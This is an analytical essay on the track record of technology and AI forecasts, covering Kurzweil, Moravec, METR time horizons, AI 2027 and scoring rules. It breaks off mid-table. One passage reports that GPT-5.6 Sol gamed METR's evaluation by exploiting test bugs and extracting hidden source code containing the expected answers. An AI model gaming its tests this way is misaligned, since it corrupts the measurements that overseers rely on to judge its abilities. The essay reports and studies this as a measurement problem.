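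Caplan's perfect record shows that a hit rate is a poor measure of foresight. If his 23 bets had been coin flips, he would have had about one chance in eight million of winning them all. But he mostly looks for people with unrealistic opinions and bets against them, and he once offered odds of 100 to 1. Luu points out that someone using this method will never predict a big change until it is already very likely. Someone who bets each year that no technological revolution will happen in the next twelve months will have an excellent hit rate but will miss the revolution if it comes.

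### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reached a more favorable verdict on a different group. He remembered the phrase "Big Three" of science fiction, searched for it, and accepted the names that came up: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The consultancy Arb Research then collected more than 400 predictions from their nonfiction and classed each as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Excluding the ambiguous predictions and near misses, about a third of Heinlein's predictions and a little under half of Asimov's and Clarke's were right. In 1964, for example, Asimov predicted that people would use a phone's screen to study documents and photographs and to read passages from books.

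Luu objects to leaving out near misses, because they are still misses. He is right, but this can account for only a modest part of the gap. If 40 predictions in 100 are right, 45 are wrong and 15 are near misses, accuracy is 47% when the near misses are left out and 40% when they are all counted as wrong.

His complaint about vagueness is more serious. Arb gave full marks to a statement that computers "may well" foster human creativity, and to a string of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sports. Arb itself noted that almost none of the predictions named a year and a measurable result. Readers, offered a $10 bounty for errors, also found doubtful gradings. Arb had marked as correct Heinlein's prediction that a continent-wide electronic brain would control all aircraft, apparently because autopilots exist. A reader objected that it was a plain miss, and the data collector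 changed the grade to ambiguous.

Karnofsky has the better case on whether long-range forecasts are hopeless. Luu concedes that the three writers would still score well above the futurists on his own list under stricter grading, so not everyone who writes about the distant future has a success rate of 10% or less. The three may not be a fair sample, though. One commenter suggested that science fiction authors become classics partly because the futures they imagined have not come to look ridiculous. Karnofsky chose the writers by searching for a standard phrase, which kept his own hindsight from influencing the choice, but the hindsight of the readers who made them famous could still have influenced it.

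Karnofsky and Luu disagree most about what the record implies for forecasts of AI. Karnofsky argues that recent forecasters of transformative AI should do better than the Big Three, who were making casual predictions, because they have written long reports, practised calibration and stated probabilities. Luu replies that a probability is only as good as the model behind it. In one of those reports, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 runs from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing becomes, and Luu considers the report's estimate of that improvement a guess by someone outside the chip industry. Luu is more convincing. The science fiction writers stated no probabilities, so their record is not evidence that people who do state them are well calibrated, although stating them at least lets others check the forecasts later.

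### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, attached a level of confidence to their forecasts. Their 1967 book *The Year 2000* lists one hundred technical innovations that they called "very likely" before the century ended. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright 2002) used a panel of eight technologists and futurists to judge the list. Coefficient Giving's own evaluation of the book accepted Albright's method as reasonable.

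The panel judged fewer than half of the hundred forecasts to be good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, but none of the other eight fields reached 50%. The successes included personal pagers, which Kahn and Wiener thought might become two-way pocket phones.

If "very likely" means 90% and about 45% of the innovations arrived, the list as a whole has a Brier score of 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 from assigning 50% to every forecast. The forecasts about computers and communication, 80% of which were correct, have a score of 0.17. Kahn and Wiener were therefore badly overconfident about technology in general but only slightly overconfident about computing.

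Albright attributes the difference to sustained trends. As costs fell, more people could afford to innovate in computing, which kept the trend going. The economist John Kay looked at the predictions that failed. Cities aren't lit by artificial moons, nobody lives in undersea colonies, and the fabrics people wear have barely changed. Someone in 1966 who projected forward the pace of the preceding years in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more change than happened. Kay suggests that progress in electronics may have led people to exaggerate how fast everything else is changing.

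That is a serious problem for the claim that technology as a whole accelerates, because the list covered many fields and its compilers had no reason to favour the slow ones. The list also gives a rough baseline for Kurzweil. His predictions for 2019 were mostly about computing, the easiest field on the 1967 list, and were made only 20 years ahead instead of 33. Even so, volunteers judged only about a quarter of them at least weakly true. His predictions were usually more specific, which explains some of the difference but probably not all.

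A panel also judges forecasts more harshly than the forecasters do. The futurist Andy Hines put his own and his colleagues' accuracy at about 67%, but rereading Albright's result made him more skeptical of such figures.

### Accuracy by method and horizon

Lists by famous authors are a small part of technology forecasting, much of which consists of reports for companies and governments. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine attributes of such forecasts affected their accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. However, experts forecast the largest number of events that eventually happened. This suggests that experts are better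 at judging whether something will happen, while trend models are better at judging when.

Carie Mullins, one of the co-authors, did related work for the American defence department. *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (New Space Economy, 2026) reports that her work also found quantitative trends predicted timing better than opinion did. This supports Kurzweil's preference for curves over intuition, but only where there is a curve to extend. In 1999, there was no data series from which to extrapolate the year people would stop using keyboards.

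Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to expect events too late as too early. That would make Kurzweil unusual, since nearly all his errors run in one direction. But, as with Kurzweil's late hits, timing errors can be measured only for events that have happened. If 30 of 100 inventions arrive early, 30 arrive late and 40 have still not arrived after their forecast date, the measured errors are balanced even though 70 of the forecasts were too optimistic.

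Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, as in Albright's study, but the data don't show why. Forecasts made decades ahead can also be accurate. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, who later worked on the index of infantry weapons, judged in 2018 that forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 had been quite accurate overall.

In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, looked for lessons in all such exercises with horizons of ten years or more and concluded that they teach very little. Most of the forecasts are too imprecise to grade, few state a probability, and there is usually no baseline for judging how hard they were. Hardly any study can isolate what made a forecast accurate. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments supply much of the best evidence on forecasting, found that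 experts' accuracy on political and economic questions fell towards chance about five years out. Luu considers many technology questions easier than these because they concern whether an existing trend will continue, whereas a political revolution can depend on a series of coincidences.

A hit rate also ignores developments that nobody predicted. A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record* thought futurists' failure to mention home computers, the web or antibiotics was worse than their overpromising. The post also compares futurists with educated opinion at the time, which most gradings don't do. It says educated opinion almost always underestimated what would become feasible, though this is an impression from reading history, not a count. If this is right, futurists could have a poor hit rate and still be better guides to what is possible than their educated contemporaries.

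### Dating AI from computing power

Forecasts of human-level AI are the closest comparison for Kurzweil's 2029 prediction. Hans Moravec made one in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated the computing power needed to do the work of the retina, scaled it up to the whole brain, and arrived at 10 trillion operations per second. If computers kept improving at their past rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

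The hardware arrived earlier than forecast, but the machines were nowhere near human intelligence. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a supercomputer that performed about 10 trillion operations per second and cost around $5 million. In late 2020 a $500 game console could perform 12 trillion per second, though at lower precision.

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) treats Moravec's 2010 date as a failed forecast of AI. In the discussion that followed, Paul Christiano called that uncharitable. He argued that the date was for hardware, and that Moravec seemed to expect AI's main effects somewhere between 2010 and 2030, with wide margins. Another reader quoted the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years" from Moravec's book, which points to 2028. Moravec also seems to have expected machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years, by 2038. The 2010 date has failed if it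 was meant for AI, but the later dates are still open.

Moravec's defenders treat hardware as a prerequisite, since serious research can begin only when researchers can afford the machines. That is plausible, but forecasting AI then also requires an estimate of the delay after the hardware arrives, which the hardware trend can't provide. Christiano's figures for chess show that the delay matters. Modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of well over 1,000. Hardware mattered more by that measure, but software looks far more important for the standard of play reached by 2015, because the old programs could not make use of so much extra computing.

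Vernor Vinge relied on the same trend in his 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity". He wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He thought this intelligence might come from computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, so Vinge added fixed dates, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

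It did not happen before 2005, which fits his forecast, and the upper limit is about four years away. As a rough calculation, suppose that "surprised" meant a 10% chance of a date before 2005 and a 10% chance of one after 2030, with the other 80% spread evenly from 2005 to the end of 2030. Since it had not happened by October 2026, only about 13 points of that 80% remain, plus the 10 points for dates after 2030. On these assumptions, the chance of a date after 2030 has risen from 10% to about 43% (10 out of 23).

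### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examines predictions about AI that two researchers collected from the literature since 1950. Of the 257 they found, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. The dates often differed by fifty years.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor results because people become good at a kind of judgement when they get quick feedback, and nobody has received feedback on the arrival of human-level AI. They also criticised arguments that derive a date for AI directly from Moore's law. The steady work of many engineers is fairly predictable, but the timing of a new idea is not, so forecasters who rely on the hardware trend first have to show that AI needs no new ideas, and many did not.

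Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. The first is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them. They rejected this because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second is that AI is always about twenty years away. They found that 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts had predicted it 16 to 25 years ahead, and that 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts did no better than non-experts and that experts' forecasts looked just like the ones that had already failed.

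The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. The paper had apparently used a column that records whether a prediction rests on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument. That column has exactly 62 entries marked yes. Using it puts Kurzweil, Moravec and several others in both groups, because the data include more than one prediction from each. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error. The study therefore can't show whether experts know more than other people about when AI will arrive.

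The clustering does not depend on those labels, since 34 of all 95 predictions (36%) fall in the ten-year range. But some of it comes from repeated entries, a preference for round numbers, and the midpoint rule, which turns "ten to thirty years" into twenty. The similarity to failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it seems. If people always predict twenty years, they will be wrong for decades and then right, and the correct forecasts will look just like the failed ones. The wide disagreement is a more solid finding, because when dates differ by fifty years, most of them must be far off.

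### The predictions that reach the public

These comparisons include only forecasters who became known to the public. In 2008 Phil Goetz argued that publishers pick the most exciting of the many authors who want to make predictions. The chosen authors are outliers who expect fast change or make strange assumptions, so any prediction the public hears about is probably wrong.

This selection effect could be large even if no author is biased. Suppose authors' estimates of when some invention will arrive are right on average but scatter around the true date with a standard deviation of 15 years. If a publisher picks the earliest of ten estimates, the published date will on average be 23 years too early. With a hundred estimates, it will be 38 years too early. The average of all the estimates would be a much better forecast.

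The failures of famous futurists are therefore weak evidence about forecasters in general, or about a method that many unknown people also use. The more rivals a striking prediction had to beat, the more a reader should discount it. The discount should be smaller for an author's later books, which a publisher may accept because the author is already well known.

Goetz's conclusion is a little too strong, because being less accurate than average doesn't make a forecast probably wrong. His argument also assumes that the average author is about right. If educated opinion underestimates what will become feasible, a preference for faster forecasts could sometimes make the published date more accurate.

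There is some evidence on how strong the selection is. AI Impacts compared public statements about the date of human-level AI with surveys, in which people answer whether or not their views are exciting. The public statements predicted somewhat earlier dates, as Goetz would expect, but the medians seemed to differ by less than a decade. Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the experts most sought by the media were less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. This also fits, although he studied politics and economics rather than technology. But Kahn and Wiener chose their hundred innovations for being likely, not exciting, and most still failed to arrive on time, so publishers can't be the only source of excess optimism.

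Luu picked the Microsoft memos because he remembered them as accurate, so they are weak support for Goetz, even though they were never meant for the public. In a proper test, graders would score the predictions in a publisher's old rejected proposals and in the books that came out in the same years, with the authors' names removed. If Goetz is right, the predictions in the rejected proposals should be more accurate and have later dates.

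## Forecasts of AI progress tested since 2025

Many predictions about the steps toward human-level AI came due in 2025 and 2026, although nobody can yet grade a forecast that it will arrive in 2029. The best known of these predictions is a trend line from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR published its data and code, so anyone can extend the line to a later date and compare it with the models that followed.

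### What METR measures

METR gives AI models a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It also pays skilled professionals to attempt many of the same tasks, and takes the typical time of those who succeed as the length of the task. For each model, it then fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR also reports an 80% time horizon, which is always shorter. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 would succeed on about 82% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks.

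METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 12-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model works alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people timed for comparison are also new to each task, so a specialist who knew the project would often be quicker than them. Horizons also vary by kind of work. A METR researcher's note on the limits of the method, METR (2026), estimates that they are 40 to 100 times lower for operating a computer by sight.

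In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The paper also said the trend might have sped up in 2024, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the possible faster doubling time at four months. But only six data points supported the faster rate, according to the blog post *METR Time Horizons*.

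### The trend against later models

The next table compares METR's measurements with a forecast that starts from a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, METR's later estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and doubles it every 207 days. Horizons are in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last two columns differ because METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026.

| Model | Forecast | Measured on original tasks | Measured on enlarged set |
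|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 71 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 104 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 150 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 191 | – | 719 (about 300–4,000) |

Every model beat the forecast, and Opus 4.6's result of about 12 hours was almost four times the forecast value. The forecast falls within every model's interval on the original tasks but within none on the enlarged set, so whether the old trend had clearly failed by the end of 2025 depends on which set METR uses. In November 2025, METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes and called it on-trend. The formula gives 2 hours 27 minutes for that date.

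The starting figure of 60 minutes is itself uncertain, with an interval from 32 to 106 minutes. Starting from 106 would raise every forecast by more than three-quarters. The models are also tested on the same tasks, so one badly chosen group of tasks can shift all their scores in the same direction.

The faster rate that METR had mentioned, a four-month doubling time, did much better. It gives a forecast of about 7 hours 10 minutes for February 2026, which is inside the interval for Opus 4.6. If the seven-month trend is taken as METR's forecast, it failed within a year, but METR had also named the faster rate as a possibility, without giving it a probability.

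### A rising rate, one step up, or the measurements?

METR's doubling times get shorter as the starting date gets later. METR (2026) gives these figures for both sets of tasks, in days:

| Models included | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196, using some original scores |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

It gives no interval for the rates since 2024. For models since 2023, the interval includes the long-run rate of 196 days on the original tasks but not on the enlarged set. This is partly because the new tasks lowered the scores of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper even though the models are the same.

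Task lengths are least certain for the longest tasks. The enlarged set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the length of the rest. If those estimates are systematically too high, part of the apparent acceleration in 2025 is not real, as METR concedes in its note on the limits of the method. Nathan Witkin argues more broadly in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. These problems matter a great deal for the claim that a model can do 12 hours of human work, but less for the growth rate, because an error that doubles every task length leaves the doubling time unchanged. To create a false acceleration, the error would have to be proportionally larger for longer tasks.

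If the long tasks take half as long as METR supposed, Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about six hours, and the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 134 days instead of 97. The doubling time would return to 207 days only if METR had overstated the tasks' length almost fourfold.

The statistical method also affects the result. In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 includes this correction, but the other figures from the enlarged set predate it. METR then tried other reasonable choices on Opus 4.6. Fitting different curves cut its horizon by up to 35%. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut it by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done extremely well on about four of them. Allowing for noise in the task lengths might cut it by another 30%, though the researcher could not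 rule out anything from zero to 60%. If all three reductions applied in full and multiplied together, the horizon would fall to about 3.3 hours, almost exactly the seven-month forecast. The reductions probably overlap, so this is close to a worst case. Measurement effects can explain much of the apparent acceleration, but explaining all of it would take an unlikely combination of errors.

Since then, models have reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. In May 2026 METR added a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. No task is longer than 30 hours, so a model that solves nearly all of them could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200. The essay *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the chart shows the trend over several years but is too noisy to show it over months. In *Why it’s getting harder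 to measure AI performance*, Timothy Lee (2026) likewise concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artifact.

Cheating made the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol even harder to measure. The model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

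Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measures progress without using human task lengths. Its Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single number. The best score on the index rose by about eight points a year before April 2024 and has risen steadily by about 14 or 15 points a year since then, which is about 90% faster. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, gives a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, eight points a year is a doubling every seven and a half months, and 15 points a year is a doubling every four months. These rates nearly match METR's two rates.

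This agreement is better evidence for a single rise in the rate of progress than for a rate that keeps rising. It does not fully confirm a single rise, because the rule of thumb comes from models that appear in both data sets. The rise may also not extend to AI in general. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Companies have trained their models heavily on such problems through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from those that pass. A fourth measure did not accelerate, but it had only about a year of data from before this kind of training.

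In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer tasks that raised the limit on what could be measured. According to Hamza Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the update found that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. These results allow a second out-of-sample test of the earlier trends. From Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025, the 89-day doubling time that METR had published in January 2026 gives 48 hours by early September, when OpenAI began releasing Astra, while the 196-day rate gives 14.5 hours. A work week is about 40 hours, so the faster trend was much closer.

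The data cannot show whether the rate was still rising during those months. The horizon doubled every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, and every 97 days between Opus 4.5 and Astra, which looks like acceleration. But splitting the same period at Opus 4.6, ten weeks later, gives doubling times of 97 days and then 121, which looks like a slowdown. Both calculations treat "about a work week" as exactly 40 hours. Growth models are hard to tell apart even with cleaner data.

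*METR Time Horizons* had predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and could no longer grow as fast. No slowdown had appeared by November 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027. Models did much worse on the update's tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR, whose staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

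### How the forecasters did

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a large forecasting tournament on the risks of the century. Some of its questions about AI came due by 2025, including when an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI experts expected this in 2030 and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on other questions) in 2035. It happened in July 2025. The experts had given it an 8.6% chance of happening by then, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

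They also underestimated scores on three written benchmarks. Across all four questions, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25% and the superforecasters about 10%. Four closely related questions about one technology are too few to show that either group forecasts badly in general. But forecasters also underestimated progress in a contest that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised in 2021. They expected the best model to score about 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, and it scored 50%. In 2026 the institute said that the median expert on its newer panel also appeared to be substantially underestimating benchmark progress.

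*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. The AI Futures Project published this scenario in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might take over AI research and reach superhuman ability by the end of 2027. When the project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found most of the qualitative ones on pace, but measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted speed. For example, the scenario predicted that models would solve 85% of the programming problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark by mid-2025. According to a reader in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong thread, the best score was about 75% that August, up from about 64% when the scenario appeared, which is roughly half the predicted gain.

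Another reader in the thread doubted the accelerating curve behind the scenario, which put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes, and the reader couldn't see how any model that year would do eight times better. None did, but Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026, only a few months late. On this measure, the evidence against the curve had looked very strong in August but was much weaker by spring, though METR had changed its tasks in between.

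AI progress can be faster than experts expected and still slower than the scenario predicted. In 2022 experts expected the gold medal to take eight years and it took three, so their forecast implied a little over a third of the actual pace. Progress has run at 65% of the scenario's pace, so the scenario was about one and a half times as fast as reality. These figures come from different measures, but they show how wide the gap is between a cautious expert forecast and a scenario of runaway growth.

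The two forecasts also depend on different events. A benchmark question resolves as soon as one model reaches the score, and companies compete to be first. A scenario holds only if the benchmark score leads to useful work, the work speeds up research, and the faster research produces the next model on schedule. A delay at any stage pushes back everything after it. Kurzweil had the same problem when he moved from forecasting computing power to forecasting what computers would do.

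Many other forecasts are now close to his forecast of human-level AI by 2029. On Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system was about fifty years away in 2020, 2031 by the end of 2024, 2033 by early 2026, and October 2032 in July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, said in late 2025 that he expected the decisive advances around 2030. A year later, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted him as saying that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen "in 2027 after all".

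Revising a forecast is not a fault in itself, but if a probability is well calibrated and uses all the available evidence, upward and downward revisions should cancel out on average. The long shift from the 2070s to 2031 therefore suggests that the early Metaculus forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, or that forecasters reacted too little to each piece of news. The smaller revisions since then have gone in both directions, as they should, but that doesn't show whether 2032 is right.

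The forecast date also depends heavily on how much acceleration the forecaster assumes. The AI Futures Project's later model has a parameter for how much harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. If each doubling is easier than the last, the horizon grows superexponentially. According to METR's note on the limits of its method, changing this parameter alone can move the forecast arrival of a fully automated programmer between 2028 and 2050. There is a reasonable argument that growth must become superexponential at some point, since an AI that could do anything a person can would have no finite horizon, but this doesn't establish when the change would happen.

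### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI had begun to improve AI, that would be an obvious cause of a rising growth rate. This is the feedback loop in Kurzweil's and Yudkowsky's arguments, and companies now publish measurements relevant to it.

The most important evidence for a speed-up comes from four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Their report of 5 November 2026 used Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 and that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Using the 1.9 estimate, the pace without AI's help would have been about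 1.2 times the old one.

Some people had expected much less. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 and that METR's team had not foreseen substantial acceleration. He considers the result several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although progress on another set of measures had run at 65% of the scenario's pace.

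Outsiders can't check the result, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it could help competitors. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times, and a later document gave 1.7. METR reached 1.9 by adding unreleased models. thezvi accepts that, with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump with Mythos and no other change of pace. In dprkay (2026), *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong user replotted the published points and found that a jump plus a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well. A jump happens only once, so a forecaster who reads it as part of the slope will expect too much progress in 2027.

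METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Naam replies that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR and Naam could both be right, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments while its training runs grow at the old rate. The faster pace may then partly reflect more effort, as with Moore's law. METR also allowed that growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

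Anthropic's employees reported far larger gains, of about 12 times, in informal polls. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In a randomised trial that it ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since and may well save time now, but people probably haven't become better at judging how much. Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, the overall speed-up could be modest. If AI makes half of all research work 12 times faster and doesn't speed up the other half, the whole project goes only 1.85 times as fast.

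OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often AI agents completed real research tasks on their own in March and October 2026.

| Human time the task would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Supporters of short timelines can fairly point to this rapid improvement. However, success rates varied a lot by type of task. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

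Fitting METR's curve to the two figures for each month gives a rough time horizon for real work at OpenAI. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 15 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are weak because each curve rests on two points, and the 80% figures extend it far below the shortest tasks in the table. But Naam, using fuller data, estimates a similar 80% horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting upwards for ambiguous or impossible requests, and nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

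Naam concludes that the famous charts mislead people about both the level and the growth of AI's abilities. He is convincing about the level. Many readers of METR's chart assumed that the tasks matched a specialist's work, though METR never claimed this. On growth, his case depends on choosing an 80% success rate. Research can benefit from an agent that fails half the time if failures are easy to spot, as they are when a program either runs or doesn't. If somebody has to check every result line by line, the 80% figure or an even stricter one is the better guide.

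METR has also tried to measure AI's contribution in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% gain took about $2,500 of human labour, then let six AI models continue from a recent record with up to $10,000 each. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, while METR estimated that $10,000 of human work would have gained about 4%. The human figure is very uncertain, and these models were older than the ones behind Anthropic's reported acceleration, so the test doesn't refute METR's finding about that acceleration. But it shows that agents could do well on long, checkable tasks and still be poor value for finding new improvements.

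METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in this and had changed its mind several times about the likely obstacles. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. If Anthropic's faster pace is real and other companies share it, the best public scores on Epoch's index should start to rise by clearly more than 15 points a year as the unreleased models come out, which had not happened by September 2026.

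## How to test a forecast of acceleration

A fair test of a forecast settles in advance the choices that affect how it will be judged. Many disputes over past forecasts arose because the forecaster left such a choice open until the results were known. For example, Kurzweil's curve for computing was either right or a hundred times too high for 2023, depending on what counts as a calculation.

The forecaster first chooses the quantity and the data source, before seeing any outcomes. "Computing power per dollar" is too vague unless the forecaster also specifies the type of calculation, the source of the prices and how to treat inflation. The forecaster should also state which edition of the data will be used to score the forecast, since publishers revise their series, as METR did when it enlarged its set of tasks.

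The forecaster then states a full probability distribution over the possible outcomes, including "never" if the forecast is for the date of an event. A bare range such as "20-fold to 60-fold" isn't enough, because a reader can't tell how likely the forecaster thinks 70-fold is.

A baseline forecast made from the same data shows how hard the question was. For a claim of acceleration, the natural baseline is an unchanged growth rate with a realistic error band. Weather forecasters often report a skill score, which *Gradient-Boosted Mixture Regression Models for Postprocessing Ensemble Weather Forecasts* (2024) describes as the relative improvement over a reference forecast. When zero is a perfect score, skill is one minus the forecast's score divided by the baseline's, and a negative result means the forecast did worse than the baseline. If Kurzweil had given a 90% probability to each of his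 predictions for 2019, his Brier score would have been 0.60. A baseline that gave a 50% probability to each would have scored 0.25, so his skill score would have been −1.4.

The resolution criterion has to specify a date and a judge, and it should cover awkward cases, such as a benchmark that becomes too easy to measure further progress.

Finally, the forecaster picks a proper scoring rule, also before the outcome is known. According to *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020), two strictly proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasts differently.

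### Two forecasts scored on one outcome

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

score = log₂ p

With base-2 logarithms, scores are measured in bits. A forecaster who gave the actual outcome a 50% probability scores −1, one who gave it 25% scores −2, and one who gave it 100% scores 0, the maximum. Giving it 0% scores minus infinity, so a forecaster who calls something inevitable risks a penalty that no later success can offset.

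*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* recommends always including the logarithmic score. It is the only strictly proper rule that is local, meaning it ignores how the forecaster spread probability over outcomes that did not happen. It also ranks forecasts the same way whatever scale the variable is measured on, whereas some other rules can rank them differently on different scales. This matters for growth, which one person may record as 64-fold and another as six doublings.

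Suppose a technology has doubled in performance every two years. One forecaster expects that to continue, which gives five doublings (32-fold) in ten years. Another expects each doubling to take 10% less time than the one before, which gives about 6.6 doublings (96-fold). Both attach a standard deviation of two doublings, about what Farmer and Lafond's corrected formula gives for such a technology with 20 years of data. Their probabilities, rounded to add up to 100%, and the resulting scores are:

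| Growth after ten years | Constant rate | Accelerating | Score, constant rate | Score, accelerating |
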